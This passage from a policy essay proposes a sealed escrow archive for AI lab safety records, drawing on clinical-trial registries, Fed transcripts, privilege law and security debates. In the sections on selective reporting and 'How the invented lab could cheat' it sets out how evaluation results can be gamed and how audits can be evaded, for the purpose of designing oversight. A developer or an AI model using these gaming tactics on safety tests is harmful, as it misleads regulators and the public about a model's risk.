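4. The sponsor also submits the trial's full plan, including amendments, but may black out trade secrets.

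A company can delay its results by certifying, before the one-year deadline, that it is still seeking approval for the product. The results are then due 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the product or two years after the certification, whichever comes first. A company that certifies on the last possible day can therefore keep its results private for up to three years after the main data came in. Phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, are exempt altogether.

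In the invented case with scores of 31%, 44% and 52%, a similar entry, made before the lab saw any scores, would have listed the test, the checkpoint, the number of runs and the rule for combining the scores.

### Late and missing results

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre made the most thorough check of compliance with the 2017 regulation. They downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month and applied the regulation's definitions to every entry. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report results. Sponsors had reported 2,686 of them (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9%) on time, and the on-time share had stopped improving more than a year earlier. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time share, at 31.4%.

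After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the sponsors with the most trials had about twelve times the odds of reporting on time as those with the fewest. A frontier developer with a compliance department is more like a big drug company than a hospital running its only trial, so the overall figure may be too pessimistic for such a developer.

A result missing from the registry may still be public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Of these, 46% had results in the registry, while 69% had them in a journal article.

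The newest figure comes from the FDA, which wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on March 30, 2026, to remind them of the law. By its analysis, 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers had no results in the registry. That is lower than the 36% in 2019, but the two figures may not be comparable because the FDA did not disclose the period it examined, as the law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

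The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but found no sign that the agency had fined anyone. In July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices named eight companies, researchers and other sponsors and showed no fines against them. The FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013. A campaign group petitioned the agency to start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA refused but began publishing its preliminary warnings.

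Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), most of them at the FDA, defend this record in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. They call the warnings "very effective for those trials receiving notices" and worry that critics pay too much attention to enforcement. But if the letters work so well, it is hard to see why the agency sent only 232 in thirteen years, when 1,523 trials were overdue in September 2019.

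### Switched outcomes and late registration

A sponsor can report on time and still mislead people by reporting something other than what it planned to measure. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared all 67 trial reports that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with each trial's original plan or registry entry. They accepted any change that the trial researchers had declared, but still found discrepancies in 58 of the reports. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new.

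The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 articles, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received, although both had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke and belonged to the group of editors behind the 2005 rule.

Researchers can also game a registry by registering late. Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, examined 486 trials in ten specialist journals. Researchers never registered 47 of them, and registered another 99 over 30 days after enrolment began. In 67 of those 99 trials, they could already have seen primary results from their first patients. Of the unregistered trials, 89% reported favourable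 findings, compared with 64% of the registered ones. Researchers who skip registration may differ in other ways, so selective reporting may not explain the whole gap.

Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Other journals eventually published 155 of them, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule on advance registration. When the *BMJ* asked authors who had registered late whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered, and 60 of them wrongly said yes. Blanco and colleagues took each trial's start date from the manuscript because other researchers had caught authors changing the date in the registry to make a late registration look on time.

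### What registration changed

Without a registry, DeVito and colleagues could not have counted the missing results, and the COMPare team would have had fewer original plans to compare with the articles. Registration also spread far beyond what the law requires. Califf and colleagues report that ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of them not legally required to report.

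Registration may also have led researchers to report results more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal. Standard treatment also improved over those decades, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, so registration probably explains only part of the drop.

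Good evidence supports both the critics' claim that people break the rules when nobody enforces them and the supporters' claim that registration exposes the violations. But outsiders such as DeVito and the COMPare team found those violations using public entries, which they couldn't do with a completely sealed AI archive. The custodian should therefore publish a list of registered tests, with their dates and whether the results have arrived, and keep the contents sealed. It could also name the lab responsible for each overdue result, as DeVito and colleagues' website does for the sponsors of overdue trials.

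A sealed deposit would improve on clinical trial registries in one respect. Companies can delay their trial results because the registry publishes them. A custodian would keep a lab's results sealed, so the lab would have no commercial reason to send them three years late.

### Picking the best of many AI tests

AI developers have already reported test results selectively. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score each model, and its ranking has greatly influenced the industry. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site also did not guarantee that the ranked version was the one the public could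 use. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, and the Arena's organisers disputed the charge of favouritism.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

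The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 10 points. The best of 27 random draws averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so a company that submitted 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 20 points too high by luck alone.

On a test for dangerous capabilities, a lab would want the lowest score instead. Suppose a model's true success rate is 55%, above the invented lab's limit of 50%. If the lab ran the test 27 times, each on 100 fresh tasks, the lowest score would average about 45%. The lab could report that score with full documentation and release the model under its own rule.

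To stop this, Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. They accept that companies have good reasons to test privately before a release, but they object to letting a company withdraw the scores it dislikes.

### Proposals to register AI evaluations

Several recent proposals would bring advance registration to AI testing, though none is legally binding. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. An escrow custodian could serve as that third party.

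The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has an item on whether a dated public plan set out how the designers would choose and exclude tasks before anyone built the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that reviewers at conferences and journals ask how many configurations the researchers tried. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for compulsory registration in AI research, but notes that no publication venue required it and that a mandate would need the venues' agreement. Researchers in other fields report that registration adds stress and lengthens projects, but they mostly recommend it anyway.

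These proposals depend on academic publishing, which gives them little power over a company. A drug researcher needs a journal, but an AI lab can announce a model on its own website. The editors' approach would work only if someone whose approval the lab wants, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, refused unregistered results.

The evaluation in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used a strict form of registration. It began with 14 existing models in 11 configurations each, or 154 combinations from which a careless researcher could pick the one that gave the preferred result. On March 25, 2026, the researchers registered their final method and the rule for choosing which future models to test. The main result then had to come from the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20, so they could not have adjusted the method to suit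 that model's results. A lab could similarly register its safety tests before training produces the checkpoint they will apply to.

### How the invented lab could cheat

The lab has several ways to make its deposit misleading without forging a file.

A lab could register three plans before the first run, one to report the average score, one the highest and one the last. Once it saw the results, it could reveal only the plan whose score suited it, such as the average. If the lab had published only cryptographic commitments to the plans, nobody else could tell what the other two contained. To prevent this, the custodian could give each test a serial number and accept one plan per number. The lab could still amend the plan, as medical researchers can, but the old version would stay in the archive, and the new one would need a date and a reason.

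The lab could also leave out a run. Suppose the model scores 58% on a fourth run and the lab deposits only the first three transcripts. If the testing software had to obtain a serial number from the custodian before each run, the custodian would see a fourth number with no result, and the lab would have to supply the result or explain why there was none. A crashed run would need a one-line explanation. To hide a bad score, staff would have to decide to run the test outside the system before knowing the score, which takes planning and is much harder to pass off as an oversight.

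Writing the plan after the run is easier in AI than in medicine. A drug trial produces few results in its first 21 days, so the legal grace period does little harm. An AI test might finish in an afternoon, so with any grace period the lab could see the 52% and then register a plan to report an average. The testing software should not start a test without a registered plan. Auditors should also take the start time from the computers that ran the test rather than from the lab's entry. Blanco and colleagues likewise did not trust the start dates in the registries.

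A lab that floods the archive deposits the three transcripts along with 40,000 others, calls most of them exploratory, and leaves investigators to find the ones that mattered. The COMPare team needed between one and seven hours to check a single trial, and a trial has only a dozen or so outcomes. AI can help investigators search large archives, but it can miss things, as Anthropic's did when the company used it to search its own test runs. A better defence is to require the lab to name in advance the few tests that will decide a release, and to label every other run before it has a score. The custodian should reject files that arrive without an index.

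Finally, the lab could argue that the rule did not apply because the 52% came from a research checkpoint with different instructions, and only the finished product counts as a covered model. Medicine has the same weakness. Califf and colleagues estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of the registered studies that started between January 2017 and January 2023. For some trials, outsiders cannot tell whether the law applies, because that depends on a field that the registry keeps confidential. DeVito and colleagues had to leave those trials out of their count.

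An AI rule should instead cover a whole family of models. Once a training run passes the legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the rule would cover every checkpoint from it and every version that the lab later compresses, retrains or gives new instructions. A lab that considered a version exempt would still have to register it and explain why. The US trial rules offer a useful precedent. According to DeVito and colleagues, a sponsor is liable based on what its registry entry states, even if the entry is out of date, so it cannot escape liability by keeping poor records.

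### Checking runs against the job logs

Serial numbers do not help if staff run a test without requesting a number. To find such runs, an auditor needs a list that the testing team did not write. A lab's computing cluster usually has one in the log of its scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, which records who started each job, when, and on which machines. The auditor picks test jobs at random from that log and asks the custodian for the matching transcripts.

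If 5% of the runs are missing from the archive, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes none of the missing ones is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor therefore finds a gap about 95% of the time. Smaller omissions are harder to catch:

| Share of runs missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

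These figures hold only if the job log lists every test run, including the missing ones, and the auditor can recognise a test when it appears there. Either condition could easily fail. Staff could run the test on rented machines that the lab's scheduler does not control, or label it as debugging. If the model is already running on a server for other purposes, they could also test it by sending requests to that server, without starting a new job. The scheduler would record only the server, so the auditor would need the server's request log as well.

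The lab also controls the log, and someone who hides a transcript might delete the job entry too. Sending the custodian a copy of the log every hour would make later deletion pointless. The auditor could also compare the log with the cloud provider's bills or the cluster's total chip use, but this would expose a hidden training run much more reliably than a hidden test. A test that occupied 8 chips for 10 hours would use 80 chip-hours, about 0.003% of the 2.4 million that a cluster of 100,000 chips provides in a day.

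Random checks are good at catching a lab that routinely omits runs but poor at catching one that hides a single terrible score. For the few tests that decide a release, the auditor should check every job run in the weeks before the decision.

### Penalties for leaving things out

When detection is unlikely, the penalty has to be large to deter a lab from hiding a run. If an audit has a 6% chance of exposing a hidden run and the lab gains $10 million by hiding it, the fine would have to exceed about $170 million for the lab to lose money on average. The maximum fine for an overdue trial had reached $12,103 a day by the time DeVito and colleagues wrote, or about $4.4 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of $5 billion, the annual revenue at which the FRONTIER Act would start to apply to a developer.

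The FDA's record also suggests that a regulator will hesitate to impose a large fine, so some consequences should be automatic. If a registered run had no result after a week, the custodian could mark it as overdue on the public list. If the result was still missing when the lab wanted to release the model, the rule could count the run as scoring above the lab's limit. In the invented case, that would have blocked the release until the lab either produced the transcript or repeated the test with an auditor present. The lab would gain nothing by hiding a score of 58%, and if it had simply lost a harmless result, the release would be delayed by a few days.

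## Would staff stop writing down their doubts?

Memos and messages about risk are among the most revealing records a lab could deposit, and the easiest to avoid creating. A manager who expects investigators to read a reply can give it in person instead. A custodian can number every test run and notice when a result is missing, but nobody can number the conversations about how to respond to the results.

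Opponents of putting records of internal deliberations in escrow expect staff to write blander memos, settle hard questions aloud and copy a lawyer into every message. Some companies already do these things. Google let its internal chats delete automatically, and in 2022 the US Justice Department accused it of training employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails and ask for legal advice they did not need. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) warns that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records.

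Supporters expect managers to think harder about a decision if they have to explain it in writing. They also want to protect people like the objector in the invented case. If the memo is on file outside the lab, nobody can later claim there was no warning.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

Nobody has tested either prediction at an AI lab. The closest natural experiment took place at the US central bank, where the Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. When full, the committee has seven governors and the presidents of 12 regional banks, but only 12 of these 19 members vote at a time.

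From the 1970s, Fed staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff erased the tapes afterwards. Staff did record over them, but kept typed transcripts. Most members did not learn about the transcripts until October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said when they expected the public to read it.

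The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that members would stop airing half-formed ideas. Meade and Stasavage tested this in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), using transcripts from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with him aloud, even after adjustments for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The Fed had always published the votes, so publishing the transcripts should not have changed how members voted, and in Meade and Stasavage's model it did not.

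*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) compared raw counts of dissent in 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with those in 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Among voting members, spoken disagreements fell from 48 to 27, but dissenting votes fell more steeply, from 35 to 13. Something besides the transcripts may therefore have made the committee more agreeable.

Swank and colleagues suspect the real argument moved to earlier, unrecorded meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that the governors discussed policy with Greenspan the day before the committee met, in "a much truer give-and-take" than the formal session. But Meyer joined after the change, so his account cannot show that publication caused the private discussions. Calomiris (2020) also believes members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast more than half of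 the committee's dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only 4 of 76 from 1994 to 2013.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found both a benefit and a cost. It covers the 19 people who were on the committee when it learned of the transcripts, and separately analyses the two main parts of each meeting, in which members first give prepared views on the economy and then debate the interest rate. In the debate, the average member cited 45% more numbers after learning of the transcripts, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections.

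Much else changed in those years, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with veterans. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. A new member cut back on questions in the debate more than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed did, and the difference equaled 52% of the earlier average. New members also became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. But in the prepared discussion of the economy, they cited more data and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly.

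To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how far other members later took up the topics each person had raised. New members gained influence relative to veterans, with a relative rise of 2% to 12%, depending on the measure, in their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation probably outweighed greater conformity. However, influence over topics is only an indirect sign of good advice. When Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison to Meade and Stasavage's coding of spoken disagreement, they found no significant difference between new members and veterans.

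*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), a newer analysis of 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008, also supports publication. Disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among regional presidents. Yet the paper estimates that members who expected publication were more likely overall to recommend the right policy, although less likely during booms. Nobody can directly observe the right policy, so this result depends heavily on the paper's model.

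The Fed's experience is a reason to expect better-prepared arguments but stiffer discussion at an AI lab. New members of the Fed's committee asked far fewer questions, and a similar drop at a lab could matter a good deal, because a safety problem may come to light only when a junior researcher asks an awkward question.

### How a sealed archive changes the incentives

The ordinary fear of looking foolish should be weaker at a lab than it was on the Fed's committee. Committee members knew that anyone could read their words in five years, while a lab's staff would know only that investigators might read theirs if something went wrong. If one release in 50 led to an investigation, the files on the other 49 would stay sealed.

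But investigators would open the file already knowing that the release had ended badly, so a reasonable risk might look reckless to them. A manager who approved a harmful model could end up in court, which is worse than the embarrassment a committee member risked by misjudging inflation.

These incentives affect objectors and managers differently. Investigators read the records only if a release goes badly, and by then a warning against it makes its author look wise. A mistaken warning does its author little harm outside the lab, because no investigator reads it. Staff might therefore write down more doubts, including routine ones meant to protect themselves. Managers who override warnings might rarely write down why, because investigators would read their reasons only after the release had gone wrong.

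Managers at a lab can also avoid the record more easily than the Fed's committee could. The committee had to hold formal meetings, which staff taped, while a lab can approve a release over the phone. An employee who objects to a release in a memo also still has to work with the manager, who knows about the memo whether or not a custodian has sealed a copy.

### Privilege and waiver

In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, so copying a lawyer into a message does not by itself keep it out of court. A separate protection covers work product, which is material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, though an opponent with a substantial need can sometimes obtain it. The memo in the invented case would probably qualify for neither protection, because a member of the safety staff wrote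 it to argue against a release. A lawyer's opinion on whether the release would break the law would be privileged.

A company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the privilege. The leading case for California, where several of the largest labs have their headquarters, is the Ninth Circuit's *Pacific Pictures Corporation, et al v. USDC-CALA* (2012). The court held that one side in a dispute over the rights to Superman could not withhold privileged documents from its opponent, DC Comics, because it had already given them to federal prosecutors. A confidentiality agreement made afterwards cannot restore the privilege, according to Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Rejects “Selective Waiver” of Attorney-Client Privilege*.

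The Eighth Circuit let a company share privileged papers with the government and still withhold them from everyone else. By 2012, every other federal appeals court that had since considered the idea had rejected it (Holland & Knight, 2012). *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty* describes a bill that would have allowed it for companies dealing with the securities regulator, but the bill did not become law.

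A legal duty to deposit might help preserve privilege, because courts are more lenient about disclosures a party had no choice but to make, but they can define choice broadly. MIT gave privileged papers to a defence audit agency and argued that it had to. The First Circuit called the disclosure voluntary because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. A court could likewise decide that a lab had chosen to train a model above the legal threshold. Until the law changes, the safest course is to leave privileged papers out. If a lab deposits them under a separate seal, even the custodian should be unable to read them.

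Congress has already solved this problem for banks. Under 12 USC 1828(x), a bank can show privileged material to its supervisor and keep the privilege against everyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that banks therefore don't have to choose between cooperating with supervisors and protecting their legal advice. A companion provision lets federal agencies share the material with one another without waiving the privilege.

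When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it did not add the bureau to the statute's list of supervisors. According to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update*, the bureau insisted that the protection applied anyway, and Congress settled the matter by amending the law in 2012. Lawyers disagree about whether supervisors can demand privileged papers at all. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* advises that bank examiners can read an in-house lawyer's records in full, while NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view.

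A comparable law for AI records would have to settle several points:

- **Recipients.** It should name the custodian, its contractors, the auditor, the adjudicator and every agency that might investigate, so that nobody repeats the argument over the consumer bureau.
- **Scope.** It should preserve both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. New Hampshire General Court's *Privileges Not Affected by Disclosure* does this for banks in one sentence, which covers any privilege under federal or state law. Congress would have to pass the AI version, because a state cannot decide what counts as a waiver when a federal court applies federal law.
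- **Compulsion.** It should state whether a lab must deposit privileged papers, and whether investigators may read them or only a judge.
- **Sharing.** It should let investigators pass papers to other agencies without ending the privilege.
- **Limits.** It should create no new privilege. Otherwise a lab could keep an ordinary safety memo from victims by sending it to the archive.

### Confidential reports in aviation and medicine

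Such a law would preserve only the protection a document already had, so it would not protect the author of an ordinary memo, which has none. Rules in aviation and medicine also protect some ordinary safety reports, to encourage people to make them.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go directly to the FAA, which can punish pilots. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA may not use a report for enforcement. The volume of reports suggests that people trust the system, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the reports have prevented.

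The design worked much less well for railways. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 in the US joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because these companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. AI companies also have almost no labour unions, which help run another of aviation's reporting programmes.

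US hospitals have had a stronger protection since the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a registered patient safety organisation. The analysis then becomes "patient safety work product", which patients who sue generally cannot obtain. The hospital may not punish an employee who reported in good faith. The medical record remains available, so patients can still find out what treatment they received.

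The evidence on whether keeping reports out of court makes people more candid is weak. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report, but people do not always do what they say in surveys. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those, 80% thought its feedback had helped prevent further mistakes, which is encouraging but reflects only the hospitals' own opinion.

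Hospitals and patients have also fought over which records the act protects. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use it to withhold incident reports that the state constitution entitled patients to see. An AI lab would have a similar incentive to classify as many records as it could as protected safety analysis.

### What protection costs the victims

Suppose investigators find the memo in the hypothetical case, but the law allows them to use it only to improve safety. They can explain the accident and recommend changes, but the victims' lawyers cannot show a jury that an employee had warned against the release. The lab may then pay less for the harm and have less reason to prevent another accident.

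Accountability can improve safety too. Research by Kesari, cited by Wei and Heim, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. But people report more freely to an agency that cannot fine them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite rules.

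The hospital law offers a partial solution, because it protects the analysis of a mistake but not the original record of what happened. An AI law could protect confidential reports and a lab's analysis after an incident, but not the memos and test results that existed before the release. Victims could demand the lab's own copy of the memo. If the lab had lost it, a judge could release the custodian's copy.

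The law could also protect employees without protecting their employer, much as it already shields pilots from punishment based on cockpit recordings. Someone who wrote a memo, or a manager who gave an honest reason for a decision, could not be fired or personally sued over what they wrote, but the lab would remain liable for the harm. A manager might still keep quiet out of loyalty or because they own company shares, but the protection would address the fear of being fired or sued. Victims would lose little, since they would normally seek compensation from the company anyway.

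### Choosing what to deposit

If labs had to deposit only formal decisions and written dissents, staff would have little reason to change what they write down, but investigators would miss a lot of disagreement. Iaryczower and colleagues found that 22% of the views Fed committee members voiced between 1970 and 2008 differed from the final decision, compared with 7% of formal votes. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) reports that members propose two or more different policies in many meetings, even though few vote against the one the committee adopts. A lab's file could easily record a decision as unanimous when staff had disagreed about it.

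A short signed reason for each release would supply the most important missing record, the manager's answer to the objections. A lab could follow the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because it encourages preparation without inhibiting the debate. The lab could keep its brainstorming out of the archive and deposit the statement that followed.

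The statement would have to contain something investigators could check, so "We considered all concerns" would be useless. If the manager in the invented case wrote that the 52% came from a run that was given ten times as much time as any customer would get, investigators could check that against the settings of the third run. The manager should have to answer each objection on file, and everyone who approved the release should sign the statement.

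Writing these statements would take little time, because a lab would need only a few a year for its major releases, plus some for models it uses only internally. Gomez and colleagues rate the oversight of release decisions and overrides as taking fewer resources for internal auditors to check than models or technical systems, and such arrangements also change more slowly. An auditor could therefore confirm quite easily that every release had a signed reason. A lawyer might still draft it, and the manager might leave out the real motive. But signing a false statement is riskier for the manager than having an unrecorded conversation, and investigators could question the manager about the statement under oath.

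Staff might give franker reasons if the records could be used only in safety investigations. But the evidence for this is a survey of what physicians said they would do and a reporting system that worked for pilots but not for railroads, which is too little to justify keeping the records from victims. The better choice is to deposit formal decisions, written objections and signed reasons, protect the people who wrote them, and leave the company open to lawsuits. The lab could keep everyday chat for a fixed period, during which investigators could subpoena it.

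## Can the archive be kept secret and secure?

An archive that could explain an AI accident would contain several labs' models, an account of how each lab trained them, and transcripts of the most dangerous tests run on them. Few collections would attract spies or criminals more. Critics of escrow fear that a single break-in could do more harm than any accident the archive helped explain. Supporters reply that the labs already hold the same files on systems that their staff and AI agents use every day.

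That reply is incomplete. Thieves need only one copy, so keeping a second can never make theft less likely. But the added risk can be small, and it varies greatly by type of record.

### What each kind of record would give away

Checkpoints are the obvious target for theft. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has a working model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards with some further training. A ten-gigabit connection could transfer the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in 27 minutes. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with Google's support, covers outside evaluators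 rather than regulators or police, but a custodian could leak a model in the same way.

A competitor might learn more from the data manifest, training tasks and scoring code, which together are nearly enough to show how to build the model. Hurel and colleagues call this danger capability reconstruction, because the thief learns enough to build a similar model without touching the original. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A deposit under a strict duty of confidence should meet that test, but after a public leak the lab could sue the thief and still be unable to stop everyone else from using the information. The lab might also sue the government. In 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential.

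Personal data appears in several kinds of record. Training data contains people's names and contact details, an incident may involve users' conversations, and release memos name employees. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from finished models, so a checkpoint can contain personal data too.

European law gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data that EU law or a member state's law requires a company to keep. A lab that kept a European's data only because an American statute required it would need another exception, such as the one for legal claims. US regulators order deletions too. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face-recognition models it had built with its users' photos. An escrowed copy would have undermined the order.

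The custodian could handle many deletion requests by encrypting each person's records with a separate key and destroying that key when the person has a right to deletion. The published fingerprint would remain, so investigators would know that a file had existed. Nobody can remove one person's data from a finished model as cleanly. A duty to keep evidence can also override a promise to delete it, as happened with the New York Times preservation order.

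### Findings that labs will not want copied

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

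*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It also notes that the labs secure and police themselves, so outsiders have little way of knowing how safe the existing copies are.

The complete archive design would have required the labs to copy this material within a day, because a safety test that uncovers such a weakness produces a transcript containing the method. Someone who stole the transcript could skip most of the research.

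Other findings in the same field are safe to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. A record's type alone therefore doesn't show whether it is hazardous. The lab should be able to mark a transcript as hazardous, which would change where the custodian keeps it but not whether the lab has to preserve it. An auditor should check a sample of the marked files, because a lab could otherwise use the label for anything embarrassing.

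Labs already share some hazardous information with their competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have tried it out, and they may use what they receive only to improve AI safety and security. The Forum warns that companies stop sharing useful information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. Investigators would use an archive partly to assign blame, so labs are unlikely to deposit this kind of information unless the law requires them to.

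### How far "Keys Under Doormats" applies

The best-known technical case against keeping a way into encrypted data comes from a debate about messages and phones. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let the police obtain a copy of the key with legal authorisation, but it eventually abandoned the plan. When American and British leaders asked for similar access two decades later, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) argued that it would make everyone less secure.

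Part of their argument applies fully to an archive. Modern messaging systems use a new key for each exchange and then delete it, so an intruder who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Engineers call this forward secrecy, and a system that stores keys has to give it up. Investigators must be able to read an archive years after the lab deposited it, and anyone who stole the key could read it too.

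Storing access in one place also lets an attacker gain more from a single breach. Abelson and colleagues cite the US Office of Personnel Management, whose poor security exposed sensitive data from many other federal agencies. In Greece, someone used a wiretapping feature meant for lawful surveillance to eavesdrop on 100 senior members of the government for ten months in 2004 and 2005.

Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of breaking into any archive in a given year. If five labs had separate archives, thieves would steal one lab's records every ten years on average. If the labs shared one archive, thieves would break in only once every 50 years on average, but would get all five labs' records. Thieves would also try harder to break into the shared archive, though the labs could together pay for better security. Attackers are also improving. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*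 (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

Complexity is a smaller problem for an archive than for the police access that Abelson and colleagues considered. That access would involve millions of apps and thousands of police agencies around the world, whereas an archive for the largest developers would have about five depositors and few authorised readers. The police also tend to use their access secretly, which makes the system hard to test. An archive's custodian could announce every opening and invite outsiders to attack a dummy archive.

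The biggest difference is how quickly the data is needed. According to Abelson and colleagues, the police want data so quickly that it is impractical to store keys offline or split them among several people, as engineers normally would with such valuable keys. Accident investigators can usually wait a few days for a checkpoint, but they need the logs of an ongoing attack right away. The custodian would therefore have to keep recent logs on a faster system, and should never put checkpoints there.

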